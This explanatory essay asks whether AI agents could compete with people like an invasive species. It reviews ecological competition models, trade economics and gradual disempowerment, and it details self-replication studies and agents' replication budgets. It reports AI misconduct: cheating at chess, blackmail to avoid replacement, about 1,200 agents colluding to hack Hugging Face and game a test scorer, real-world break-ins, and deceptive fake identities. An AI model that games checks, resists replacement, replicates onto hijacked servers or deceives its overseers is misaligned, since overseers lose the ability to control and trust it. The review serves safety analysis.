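Boudry also uses chess programs to argue against instrumental convergence, most fully in Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*. Evolved creatures have drives that persist from one situation to the next, above all the drive to stay alive. A chess program's goal covers one game, or even one move, and no chess engine resists being switched off just before checkmate.

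Boudry thinks developers should give every AI system limited goals that apply only while the system is running and always give way to new instructions. Developers might also set the system's reward to zero if it resists shutdown.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) also argues that Omohundro's reasoning would make people afraid of simple chess algorithms. But a chess engine can only move pieces, so it would look harmless whether or not instrumental convergence were true.

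A fairer test gives the same game to a system that can do other things. The research group Palisade had general-purpose language models play Stockfish, a much stronger chess engine. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack its opponent in 37% of the games and succeeded 6% of the time, according to Slashdot's *When AI Thinks It Will Lose, It Sometimes Cheats, Study Finds*. DeepSeek R1 tried to cheat in 11% of its games without being prompted. These are old models, and they didn't gather resources or resist shutdown, but they did look outside the game for ways to win, which a chess engine cannot do.

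Open-ended tasks also make it harder to keep an agent's goals limited in the way Boudry describes. An agent that runs a shop for a year has to renew contracts, keep cash in reserve and plan for next month, and its owner would want it to keep planning ahead from one session to the next. A commenter on Boudry's essay similarly argued that agents already pursue goals over longer and longer periods and will soon do so with a fairly coherent identity.

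The rule against resisting shutdown may not work as intended either, because training can teach a system something other than what the reward was meant to encourage. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. The agent had come to treat a means as an end. Instrumental convergence would predict similar behavior with money, but for a different reason.

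Thorstad doubts that this would happen to a system trained on most of human knowledge. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that language models understand what people want, but much weaker evidence about what an agent would do during weeks of unsupervised work.

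Boudry is also unconvinced by experiments that seem to show a will to survive. In one, Claude, a model made by Anthropic, managed email for a fictional company. It discovered that the executive who planned to replace it was having an affair, and threatened to reveal it unless he cancelled the replacement. Boudry attributes this to role-play, because the scenario was full of hints pointing to blackmail. Even so, he thinks current agents are too unpredictable to have unrestricted access to anyone's email and bank account. So someone can reject instrumental convergence and still want to limit what agents can access.

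### The competition equations

An AI agent that gathers resources harms people only if they need the same resources and there is not enough for both. In *From the Sorcerer's Apprentice to Crystal Nights*, Ruffini and Castaldo (2026) apply to AI agents the categories that ecologists use for relations between species. An agent that runs in the background on idle computing capacity benefits without harming anyone, but it becomes a competitor if capacity runs short.

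The standard equations for such competition come from Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who developed them in the 1920s and 1930s:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ (1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ (1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁)/K₂)

Let population 1 be people and population 2 be agents.

- N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, and dN₁/dt and dN₂/dt are the rates at which they grow or shrink.
- r₁ and r₂ are their growth rates when they are small and have plenty of everything.
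- K₁ and K₂ are their carrying capacities, the numbers that each could sustain if the other did not exist.
- α₁₂ is the effect of one agent on the growth of the human population, compared with the effect of one more person. At 0.8, ten agents leave people as little room as eight more people would. α₂₁ is the effect of one person on the agents, compared with one more agent.

Suppose K₁ = 100, K₂ = 200, α₁₂ = 0.8 and α₂₁ = 0.5. Then 200 agents take up 0.8 × 200 = 160 places in an environment that can support only 100 people, so even a small group of people would shrink. A small group of agents among 100 people would grow, because the people take up only 0.5 × 100 = 50 of the agents' 200 places. The agents end at 200 and the people at zero.

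If α₁₂ is only 0.3, then 200 agents take up 60 of the 100 places, so a small group of people can grow. The two populations stop changing when N₁ + 0.3N₂ = 100 and N₂ + 0.5N₁ = 200. Substituting one equation into the other gives 0.85N₁ = 40, so both populations persist, with about 176 agents and about 47 people, less than half of the original 100.

The table keeps the other numbers fixed and changes only the effect of each agent on people.

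| Effect of one agent on people (α₁₂) | People at the end | Agents at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 200 |
| 0.49 | about 3 | about 199 |
| 0.3 | about 47 | about 176 |
| −0.1 (agents help people) | about 114 | about 143 |

Avoiding extinction is therefore a poor measure of success. At a competition coefficient of 0.49, people technically coexist with agents, but 97% of the human population is gone. At −0.1, each agent makes room for more people, so the human population ends up larger than it would be without agents.

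An increase in the number of agents can also change the outcome. Suppose α₁₂ stays at 0.3 but new power plants and data centres raise the agents' carrying capacity from 200 to 350. The agents can then take up 0.3 × 350 = 105 places, and people die out. This would not follow if the new agents used resources that people had no use for, because α₁₂, the average effect of an agent on people, would then fall.

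People can also restrict agents. If α₁₂ is 0.8 and these restrictions raise α₂₁ to 2.5, then 100 people can keep a few agents from multiplying, since 2.5 × 100 is more than 200. But 200 agents would also keep a few people from recovering, so whichever population is well established first displaces the other.

Among other simplifications, the equations treat the effects as constant, but people can pass laws, invent substitutes and change what they consume. Human population size is also a poor measure of the stakes, since people in rich countries have few children for reasons other than a lack of resources. N₁ makes more sense as the amount of human activity that people's share of resources can support.

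### Which resources overlap

Competitive exclusion is the ecological principle that two populations cannot both persist if the same resource limits them in the same way. In the equations ecologists use to model competition, both persist only if each population holds back its own growth more than it holds back the other's. The Soviet biologist Georgy Gause showed both outcomes with single-celled organisms in the 1930s. When he grew *Paramecium aurelia* and *Paramecium caudatum* together on the same food, *caudatum* died out. But *caudatum* survived alongside *Paramecium bursaria* because the two fed in different parts of the tube.

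Species can coexist when they rely on different resources, which ecologists call niche separation. This gives some reason for hope. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* points out that bacteria survived the arrival of animals and plants, and that some now live in animals' guts. People need oxygen and food, but machines don't. Perhaps machines could mine the outer planets and leave the Earth to people.

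Humans and AI agents both live on Earth for now, and how much their needs overlap depends on the resource. Electricity that runs a data centre cannot also heat a house. Companies can build more power stations, but this takes years, and competition is strongest during that time. Data centres themselves take up little land, though solar farms to power them could compete with crops. People can live without AI chips, but not very comfortably without the phones and medical equipment that also need chips.

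Agents and people could have very different physical needs and still compete closely for money and influence through markets and politics. An agent with money can bid for land, electricity or anything else that is for sale, even if it has no use for food or housing itself. Influence is partly relative, so a government cannot give everyone more influence over the same decision in the way it can increase the electricity supply by building power stations.

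The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a related point with what he calls the gorilla problem. Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their future depends on what people decide, and people might depend on a more intelligent AI in the same way. People cleared the forests where gorillas lived for farms, mines and timber, and they didn't have to hate gorillas to do it. Gorillas and people eat largely different food, but this niche separation did not protect gorillas from losing their habitat.

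Boudry objects in Human Progress that such comparisons project the motives of evolved animals onto machines. He quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who says that women are an advanced intelligence and did not turn into ruthless conquerors. This is a good reply to the idea that intelligence brings a desire to dominate, but it is less effective against the gorilla problem, which requires only that the stronger party use the land for something else.

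Gorillas survive today in much smaller numbers than before, largely where people have chosen to protect them. In the equations, this is closer to the 0.49 case than to extinction. Unlike gorillas, though, people have things to sell, which limits the comparison.

### Trade between unequal partners

In 1817 David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Each should specialise in its comparative advantage, meaning the goods it can make while giving up less of other goods than the other country would. This is economists' standard reply to the fear that a more capable competitor leaves no room for anyone else.

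Suppose an agent can write 10 reports or carry out 5 safety inspections in an hour, while a person can write 1 report or carry out 1 inspection. The agent is faster at both, but it could write 2 reports in the time it takes to do an inspection, while the person could write only 1. If the person does inspections for the agent in exchange for 1.5 reports each, both gain.

| In 10 hours each | Without trade | With trade |
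|---|---|---|
| Person | 5 reports, 5 inspections | 7.5 reports, 5 inspections |
| Agent | 80 reports, 10 inspections | 82.5 reports, 10 inspections |

The person spends all 10 hours on inspections and trades 5 inspections to the agent for 7.5 reports. The agent now needs 1 hour for inspections instead of 2, so it writes 90 reports, including the 7.5 it trades.

The example gives the agent only 10 hours, but in reality whoever owns the compute can start another copy when there is profitable work. Suppose an agent costs $1 an hour to run and does five inspections in that time. Each inspection then costs 20 cents, and no customer will pay a person much more than that. The person earns at most about $2 in 10 hours. Writing reports would earn only about $1, so the person still has a comparative advantage in inspections, but $2 is not enough to live on if food and rent cost $20 a day.

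A person's wage cannot stay above the cost of an agent that does the same work equally well. Comparative advantage guarantees some wage at which both sides gain from trade, but that wage may be too low to live on. Food may also become more expensive if agents' owners bid for the land and energy used to produce it.

Scarce compute would raise the person's wage. If an hour of agent time cost $100, an inspection by an agent would cost $20, and the person could earn up to $200 in 10 hours. But a price that far above the cost of running an agent would encourage companies to build more data centres, which would bring the wage back down. People would keep higher wages in work where customers specifically want a person, since an agent does not supply the same service there.

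People who warn of displacement usually cite working horses. Horses could still pull carts after tractors and lorries arrived, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed, and the number of working horses collapsed. Unlike horses, people own land, houses and shares, and can vote for taxes and benefits. People whose labour has lost its value might therefore live well on other income, as long as others respect their property and their votes.

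Trade also needs some protection against robbery. Many Indigenous peoples in North America sold furs to Europeans for generations and still lost most of their land. An agent that could take what it needed more easily than it could buy it would have no economic reason to trade, unless something made taking harder or riskier. Some proposals to give agents legal rights aim to make peaceful trade the better choice for both sides.

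### Agents that act for themselves

Even if some agents have goals that conflict with human ones, they might still cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them, as different species often do. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander close to their young. The wolves leave the young alone, apparently because rodents are easier to catch near the herd. People keep bees for crop pollination, avoid jellyfish and almost completely ignore plankton.

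On this view, greater capability should not make an attack more likely. An agent clever enough to eliminate people could also find ways around them, and fighting harms even the stronger side because the weaker side hits back. The agent would also be easier to trade with than an animal because people could communicate with it. People might gladly hire ants to inspect narrow pipes if they could explain the job to them.

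These examples make deliberate extermination less plausible, but they are less reassuring about competition for resources. Jellyfish and plankton don't occupy land that people want, but rainforest animals live on land that people want for farming, and human indifference has been disastrous for many of them. Cooperation also lasts only as long as the partner is useful. People protect honeybees because pollinating by hand would cost more. Similarly, the cost of replacing a human worker would limit both the worker's wage and an agent's reason to cooperate with them.

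Ruffini and Castaldo point out that cooperation between species lasts where the partners can punish cheating and reward good conduct. They think people could arrange similar conditions for agents that have their own survival goals, for example by making access to compute depend on compliance. They expect competition by default if such agents rely on scarce resources that people also use.

Ruffini and Castaldo do not place today's agents in this group. An assistant that sorts someone's email takes its objective from its user, and its owner can switch it off. The main dangers are mistakes, vague instructions and attackers who hijack it. Whether an agent could cover its own costs is a separate question, but most agents now depend on people for both their money and their goals.

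### Firms and states that use agents

If agents mostly serve their owners, the competitors are the firms and governments that own them. According to Scientific American, the most immediate threat is likely to come from combinations of people and machines, such as a human-owned company where machines handle operations and research. Owners may want to dominate others even if the machines do not, and people who own no AI could end up unemployed and poor.

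The article describes a scenario with two states run by AI, in which people no longer contribute much to the economy. One state devotes itself to its citizens' comfort, while the other spends less on its citizens and more on resources and technology. If they start out equal and the first grows by 3% a year while the second grows by 5%, the second is about 2.6 times as large after 50 years. It might eventually take over the first, and then decide that it doesn't need its own citizens either.

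*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions lose a reason to attend to what people want. This could happen even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

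Losing influence in one area makes it harder for people to resist losing it in another. Workers whose labour is no longer needed cannot pressure a company by striking. The company can then spend more of its income on lobbying, and a government that gets most of its revenue from such companies has less to fear from voters. Kulveit and his co-authors think people could permanently lose their influence this way.

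One reply is that people would still own the companies and could vote for a share of the income. Welfare states already support millions of pensioners without losing out to states that neglect the elderly. But pensioners have relatives who work and pay taxes, and most workers expect to retire. A population in which hardly anyone worked would have less leverage, so the comparison is only partly reassuring.

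Another reply is that well-aligned agents would help people notice the problem and organise against it. An agent could explain a proposed law, find others who object and draft an alternative. This could help a great deal within one country, but coordination between rival states would be harder, because a government that slowed down to protect its citizens' influence might fall behind one that did not. The two-state example assumes that falling behind is fatal, but small rich countries have survived next to larger ones for centuries with the help of alliances and deterrence.

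A third possibility is that a few owners stay in charge while everyone else loses influence. For most people this would hardly be better than losing to machines. Limits on what agents can do wouldn't solve this problem, because they would leave the owners in control. Wider ownership, taxation and competition law would reduce the owners' power.

Countries that depend on oil revenue give some idea of what happens when a state no longer needs most of its citizens' work. Several have governments that tax their people lightly and give them little say. But Norway shares its oil wealth widely and has remained democratic. It was already a well-established democracy when companies discovered the first large oil field off its coast in 1969, so its citizens could decide how to use the money before the state came to rely on it.

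## How close agents are to surviving without people

To become a population without owners, AI agents would need copies of their weights, compute to run them, income to pay for the compute, the ability to move to new machines, and a way to withstand people's attempts to remove them. They would still sell their work to people and run on chips and electricity that people produce.

### Four levels of independence

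Dawn Song identifies four traits of a self-sovereign agent: operational independence, resource autonomy, persistence and adaptive capability. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which Song co-wrote, arranges these traits into levels that an agent could reach one after another.

| Level | What the agent can do | How people can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools over many steps, on a sponsor's account | Close the program or cancel its access |
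| 2 | Hold money and earn enough to cover its costs | Shut down the machine or account it runs on |
| 3 | Start new copies of itself on other machines | Remove copies faster than they multiply |
| 4 | Change its methods, tools and code when conditions change | Remove copies while the agent adjusts to each countermeasure |

Qu and colleagues know of no agent at level 4. Operational independence is the trait with the most evidence. Agents at Anthropic, for example, wrote a C compiler of about 100,000 lines with little human guidance. But agents that work for a long time tend to build on their early mistakes, which is more serious if no one is there to correct them.

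The ability to adapt would let an agent keep operating when a website changes its rules or it loses a source of income. Agents can already rewrite their own instructions and tools, but the changes often break something that worked before. A company can then restore the old version, but an agent on its own would have to notice the fault and undo the change, possibly while running the faulty version.

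An agent with resource autonomy and persistence would be independent of its owner. Researchers have tested many of the skills this would require, mostly in simulations or on machines set up for the tests.

### Tests of self-replication

An agent cannot copy itself without its model's weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, including an agent built on it. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on protected servers, so an agent built on one of those models would have to steal them.

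*RepliBench*, a set of tests published in 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers this step and the later ones. It divides replication into obtaining weights, obtaining money or compute, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping that copy running beyond people's control. Its 20 types of task include opening an account with a cloud-computing company and having the agent make a copy of itself that can make a further copy.

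AISI tested seven models. The best one passed 15 of the 20 task types, or 9 counting only the hardest versions. To pass, a model needed a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This standard is generous, since a model that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts meets it. That success rate may be enough for an agent that can keep trying unnoticed, but not if its first failure sets off an alarm.

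The models were good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency. All of them failed a simulated identity check like those banks use, though AISI expected better image generators to change that. They also struggled to get model weights past realistic defences and to set up copies that would last.

AISI made the tasks easier than real life by simulating the outside services and testing each skill separately. If an agent has a 60% chance of completing each of four independent steps, its chance of completing all four is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. AISI therefore treats failure on these tasks as evidence that a model cannot replicate, but does not treat success as proof that it can.

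Scores have risen quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared models on 11 of the 20 task types. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. Those two were still better at getting money and compute than at installing copies and keeping them running. AISI thought the two models, which are now more than a year old, were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

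In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested self-replication from start to finish. They told 32 AI systems, all built on downloadable models, to replicate themselves, and gave each ten tries. A try succeeded if a separate copy was running at the end and answered messages. Eleven systems succeeded at least once, and the best two succeeded seven times. One that succeeded three times was small enough to run on a personal computer.

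The systems had to work out the procedure themselves and install software that the researchers had deliberately left out. But nobody tried to stop them, and the researchers gave them the access details for a target machine that already had a suitable processor, so they didn't have to find, pay for or break into one.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade, 2026) made the task harder by requiring agents to break into the target server. Each agent then had to install a working model there, along with the software and instructions that would make the model an agent.

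| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (open) | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

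Air and colleagues exclude refusals from their success rates. This is reasonable for estimating what someone could do on purpose, because anyone who runs an open model can train it to stop refusing. The rates for all runs are a better guide to how the models behave without that training.

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead. This showed that they could set up another agent on a machine they had broken into, but not that they could copy themselves.

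Breaking in was easier than installing a working copy. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs, but got a copy working in only two. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, was far better at installation. If this progress continues, installation will soon stop being much of an obstacle.

A copy could also make further copies. In one demonstration, the researchers gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made one in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help. The researchers then ended the experiment.

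The larger Qwen model was less reliable in repeated trials. Excluding refusals, it succeeded in 19% of runs at the first stage, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, even though the researchers started each stage from a copy that worked. If the stages were independent, it would complete all three about once in a thousand attempts.

Still, a population can grow even if most attempts fail. An agent that succeeds 9% of the time needs about 11 attempts for each new copy. In the experiments, copying took 30 to 60 minutes, so an agent with plenty of targets could make a new copy in about half a day.

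The experiment supplied those targets. Each server had one simple security flaw, no system for detecting intruders, and login details stored where the agent could find them. Each had a powerful graphics processor and, for the larger Qwen model, room for about 119 gigabytes of weights. The agent knew the server's address. Few servers on the internet have suitable processors. Air and colleagues think finding suitable servers with exploitable flaws would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

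A human criminal could help an agent spread, for example by giving it a list of vulnerable servers. Outside experts cited in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals who use agents than about agents that act alone. This distinction matters less once copies of an agent are spreading. Müller and colleagues base their warning about the ecosystem scenario partly on the studies by Air, Pan and their colleagues.

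### An agent's budget

An agent that rents its compute doesn't need to break into anything, but it has to pay its bills. Qu and colleagues write the break-even condition as follows:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week. The costs on the right are for running the model, using other tools, renting servers and storage, paying transaction fees, and redoing failed work. An agent that breaks even can keep running, but it needs a surplus to pay for copies of itself.

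Suppose, for illustration, that an agent earns $3 an hour and spends $2 an hour on compute, its only running cost. If a new copy costs $500 to set up, the agent can afford one every 500 hours, or about 21 days, from the $1 an hour it saves. If every copy does equally well and none is lost, the population doubles every 21 days, and one agent becomes more than 130,000 in just under a year.

But 130,000 agents offering the same work would push down its price. The next table, also illustrative, keeps compute at $2 an hour and each copy at $500.

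| Earnings per hour | Savings per hour | Time to afford a copy |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $1.00 | 500 hours (about 21 days) |
| $2.50 | $0.50 | 1,000 hours (about 42 days) |
| $2.10 | $0.10 | 5,000 hours (about 7 months) |
| $2.00 | $0 | Never |

Growth therefore stops when earnings fall to $2. Ball, in Hyperdimensional, expects something like this in online freelance work, where competition among agents could push pay down to what an agent needs to keep running. Below $2, agents would use up their savings. But unlike a hungry animal, an agent could leave a copy in cheap storage and resume work when pay rose, as long as something was there to restart it.

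The compute cost in this example is realistic for a small model. Air and colleagues put the rent for the processor that runs Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour. The larger Qwen model needs two processors of a more powerful type, which together cost $5 to $8 an hour. An agent that still earned only $3 an hour would lose at least $2 an hour using the larger model, so switching helps only if the agent earns enough extra to cover the higher cost.

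Earnings of $3 an hour are more doubtful. Qu and colleagues cite a developer who said his agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, which is about $1.19 for each hour of the week. The maker of another model, MiniMax M2.5, reports that the model can run for about $1 an hour in some configurations. An agent with those earnings and that cost would save 19 cents an hour and need about three and a half months to afford a $500 copy.

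Agents did less well on the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test based on real freelance projects. One of the best agents successfully completed only 2.5% of the projects. Agents have improved since, so the result is weak evidence of what they could earn now. No standard test yet measures both what an agent earns and what it spends.

Some agents already control money. Truth Terminal, a chatbot, manages a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. But most agents of this kind rely on issuing joke cryptocurrencies, and they could lose their income if a platform changed its rules. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent could survive on one profitable speciality, or on occasional good weeks.

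They also describe ways for a developer to profit from an agent's copies. One is to tax each copy's surplus. With a 30% tax, a copy in the example above would save 70 cents an hour and need about 30 days to pay for the next one. Growth would be slower, but the developer would have a stronger motive to launch the agent. If all the copies shared one wallet instead, the developer could withdraw the money to stop them from multiplying.

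Crime could change an agent's budget much more. Ball thinks it may pay better than freelance work, and Qu and colleagues warn that an agent built for honest purposes could drift into crime if it earned more that way. An agent that ran on hijacked servers would not need an income, because the servers' owners would pay for its compute.

### Removing copies faster than they spread

Qu and colleagues also give a condition for persistence:

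λ_spawn > λ_takedown

The left side is the rate at which new working copies appear, and the right side is the rate at which people remove them. A lineage can survive the loss of many copies if it replaces them quickly enough.

In the 21-day example, suppose people remove some copies before those copies have saved enough to copy themselves. The survivors then double, so the population grows only if more than half survive each round. Starting from 100 copies, a round leaves 120 if 60% survive and 80 if 40% survive.

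Lower earnings make removal more effective. At $2.50 an hour, an agent needs 42 days to pay for a copy. If 60% of copies survive any 21-day period, only 36% survive 42 days. Of 100 copies, 36 would then remain, and each would pay for one new copy, bringing the total to 72. People could therefore shrink a population by making it harder for agents to earn money, even without finding copies any faster.

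Hijacked servers would let agents spread much faster. Air and colleagues compare the 30 to 60 minutes that copying took with the median of 10 days that companies take to detect an intruder, a figure from the security firm Mandiant. At that speed, agents could use up the vulnerable servers within reach before most owners noticed.

But a server with an expensive processor is not a typical company computer, and its owner might soon notice someone else using it. Copying also leaves traces, such as very large file transfers, although these are routine at companies that work with AI. Repairing a flaw in widely used software could protect many servers at once. None of the replication studies had people trying to remove the copies, so persistence has the weakest evidence of the four traits.

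### What agents sought in the incidents of 2026

Air and colleagues distinguish an agent's ability to replicate from its tendency to try. The agents in their experiment replicated because someone had told them to.

Other studies provide some evidence of the tendency. Pan and colleagues report cases in which an agent working on another task learned that people planned to shut it down and copied itself without being told to. The researchers had designed the scenario to test for this. Air and colleagues report that no agent tried to replicate spontaneously in AISI's own tests. The 2026 incidents are useful here because the developers involved were not testing whether their agents would try to survive.

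The largest began on 8 July, when OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each agent had to attack a program through one specified weakness, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. The test's designers estimated that 30% to 40% of the programs could not be broken in the specified way.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and that some discovered a way to leave messages for other agents. About 1,200 agents eventually used this as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI agents, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

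The agents organised themselves to an unusual degree. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and some recipients passed parts of the work on to others. The agents developed conventions for claiming a job or telling others to stop, but they still got into conflicts.

On 11 July, agents on the board got into Hugging Face's systems in an attack that involved about 700 agents. They hoped to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. According to Wijk and colleagues, this seems to have mattered more to the agents than stealing the answers. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

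The agents gathered resources, including login credentials, internet access and administrator rights, but used them to get a passing score. This fits instrumental convergence, but it is not evidence that they sought resources for their own sake or to survive.

Some agents even volunteered for experiments that could crash their run or make them fail their task, because the results might help other agents. Others took part only after recruiters pressured them. An agent that cared mainly about staying in operation would have had good reason to refuse.

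Ball observes that the agents did not copy their weights or look for replacement compute, though both would have been rational if they aimed to survive shutdown. The attack slowed once many of the agents' runs had ended, including the runs of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified.

The agents' shared knowledge outlasted individual agents, so later agents can inherit methods even if no agent copies itself. An agent could read what others had posted before it arrived, and some left behind programs that would report back after the agents' own runs had ended. The Jakarta Post reports that after an earlier message board caused an outage on 4 July, the agents rebuilt it by another route within days. It also reports that in a previous episode, agents left more than 15,000 posts on a German-language programming wiki, with advice on avoiding restrictions.

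Wijk and colleagues had limited ways to check their conclusions about motive. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied mainly the week from 7 to 13 July. They could not question the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%, to read roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, and they could not rule out that it misled them. OpenAI says the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July, a period the investigation did not cover.

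Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that three of its models had broken into three real organisations, in incidents going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that the break-ins happened during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, so the models were probably pursuing the goals of their tests against real targets. One of the models produced a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. That is very different from running 15 copies of the model, because each copy would need the weights and enough compute.

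The Jakarta Post mentions that Meta also reported an incident in which its own models acted on live systems during testing. It argues that an AI system can attack a network if it has a goal, enough skill, some access and a gap in the defences, even without a drive to acquire resources. The Hugging Face agents met all four conditions, and did their damage during runs that were going to end within days.

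## Strengths and weaknesses of the species comparison

The species comparison prompts useful questions about how many AI agents there are, what they live on and what lets them multiply. According to Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR had expected the Hugging Face investigation to find a few escaped agents that had perhaps left notes for one another. She and her colleagues instead found about 1,200 agents working in large teams, which nobody could have learned by studying one agent's behaviour.

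The comparison also works if the agents are neither conscious nor malicious. In the World Economic Forum's *AI weeds*, the former diplomat Joelle Jenny describes a scenario from 2018 in which people write programs to tidy up computer systems, then let them hide, copy themselves and change their own code. The programs slowly clog memory and bandwidth until the internet barely works. The harm is an unplanned side effect of programs using capacity that people also need.

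Recommendation algorithms have already gone through something like natural selection, according to TIME's *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*. Platforms kept the versions that held users' attention and dropped the others, so the most addictive ones spread even though they didn't want anything.

Finally, the comparison with breeding raises the question of who controls it. bb.lv's *Страшнее Терминатора* (2026), a Russian-language report on the paper by Müller and colleagues, gives the example of cockroaches, where poison kills the vulnerable ones while the resistant ones survive and breed. Killing many members of a population is therefore different from controlling its reproduction, and can leave a population that is harder to kill.

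### Where agents differ from a species

The comparison becomes less reliable when people carry over other facts about animals. Agents, for example, have makers and owners, unlike wild animals. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses a February 2024 decision in which a tribunal held Air Canada to a discount that its chatbot had mistakenly offered a customer. A government can also fine a company or order it to change its product.

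An agent's owner may be hard to find, though. Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* describes an agent that published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a programming library. The person responsible for the agent later contacted him anonymously and said it had acted on its own with little oversight.

Agents also depend, unlike weeds, on processors, electricity and cooling that people maintain. Even agents that no longer obeyed anyone would need human repair crews to replace failed parts, so they would have a practical reason not to destroy the economy that supports them. People could also look for them in data centres and cloud accounts instead of searching a continent.

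AI agents depend on people in general. But as Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, points out in Gulf News, this would not let the original developer unplug a self-sovereign agent or one running on hijacked servers.

Another difference is that copies of one model share exactly the same weights. Biologists have a rule, which William Hamilton published in 1964, for when natural selection favours helping a relative:

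rb > c

Here c is what the helper loses in offspring, b is what the relative gains, and r measures how closely they are related. For full siblings r is 1/2, so a helper that gives up one offspring must help its sibling have more than two extra. For exact copies r is 1, so the relative only has to gain more than the helper loses. If agents evolved, copies might therefore help one another far more readily than most animals do.

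Nobody bred the Hugging Face agents to cooperate this way, so Hamilton's rule does not explain why some of them risked their own runs to help others. The Indian Express' *AI's dangers are real. But are we asking the right questions?* notes that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told their story as the rise and fall of civilisations, and that critics accused him of anthropomorphism. "Sacrifice" is a misleading word here because, unlike an animal that dies for its group, an agent's weights survive the end of its run and the developer can start another copy.

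Identical copies can also fail together. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of mishandling an unusual event. If their errors are independent, about ten fail and the others can take over their work. If their errors all have the same cause, there is a 99% chance that none fail and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average number of failures is ten in both cases, but in the second, a payment system that relies on these agents could lose all of them at once.

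The uniformity of an agent's copies could help people fight a hostile population of them, because a countermeasure that stops one copy may stop them all. In the twentieth century, a fungus ruined plantations of the Gros Michel banana, whose plants were nearly identical. Copies that have different memories and instructions would be less uniform than those plants.

Agents differ from any animal that arrives in a new habitat because they are trained on human writing. Developers also collect feedback on which answers people prefer and adjust models to match, as Gabriel and colleagues describe. An agent can therefore understand a law, a contract or a request to stop, and people can explain what they want from it.

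An AI agent, unlike a rat, can also use what it knows about people to deceive them. Techdirt reports that during a test at AISI, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by inventing several identities to win over the volunteer who had to approve the code.

Developers can also change agents after releasing them, whereas no biologist could change every rabbit in Australia at once. In 2023 a software update to the companion chatbot Replika introduced new safeguards and replaced the underlying model. Many users were distraught, and one likened the change to a lobotomy, according to Gabriel and colleagues. A company can correct a fault in all the copies it runs, or introduce one by mistake, but it cannot update copies that other people have downloaded.

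Finally, AI systems may compete with one another more than with people. Members of the same species are usually one another's closest competitors because they need the same things. Two agents selling the same service need the same customers and similar processors, while a farmer competes with them mainly for electricity and land. Competition between agents might therefore limit their numbers.

There is little evidence so far about competition among AI agents. The Sunday Times column *The AI Pandora's Box is open* (2026) mentions "turf wars" between agents in Anthropic's internal reviews, but this is a second-hand account with no figures. Even if AI systems do compete with one another, they could still harm people. The recommendation algorithms in TIME's example competed with one another for people's time.

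### "Rogue" agents and the companies behind them

Techdirt takes the incidents seriously but objects to the word "rogue" because it treats software as a person and obscures more important issues. Archer and Suhendra (2026) take a similar position in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*. Higgins (2026) argues more bluntly in *There are no "rogue" AI agents* that the word lets companies avoid responsibility, and that OpenAI does not seem to have restricted its agents' access to the outside databases they got into.

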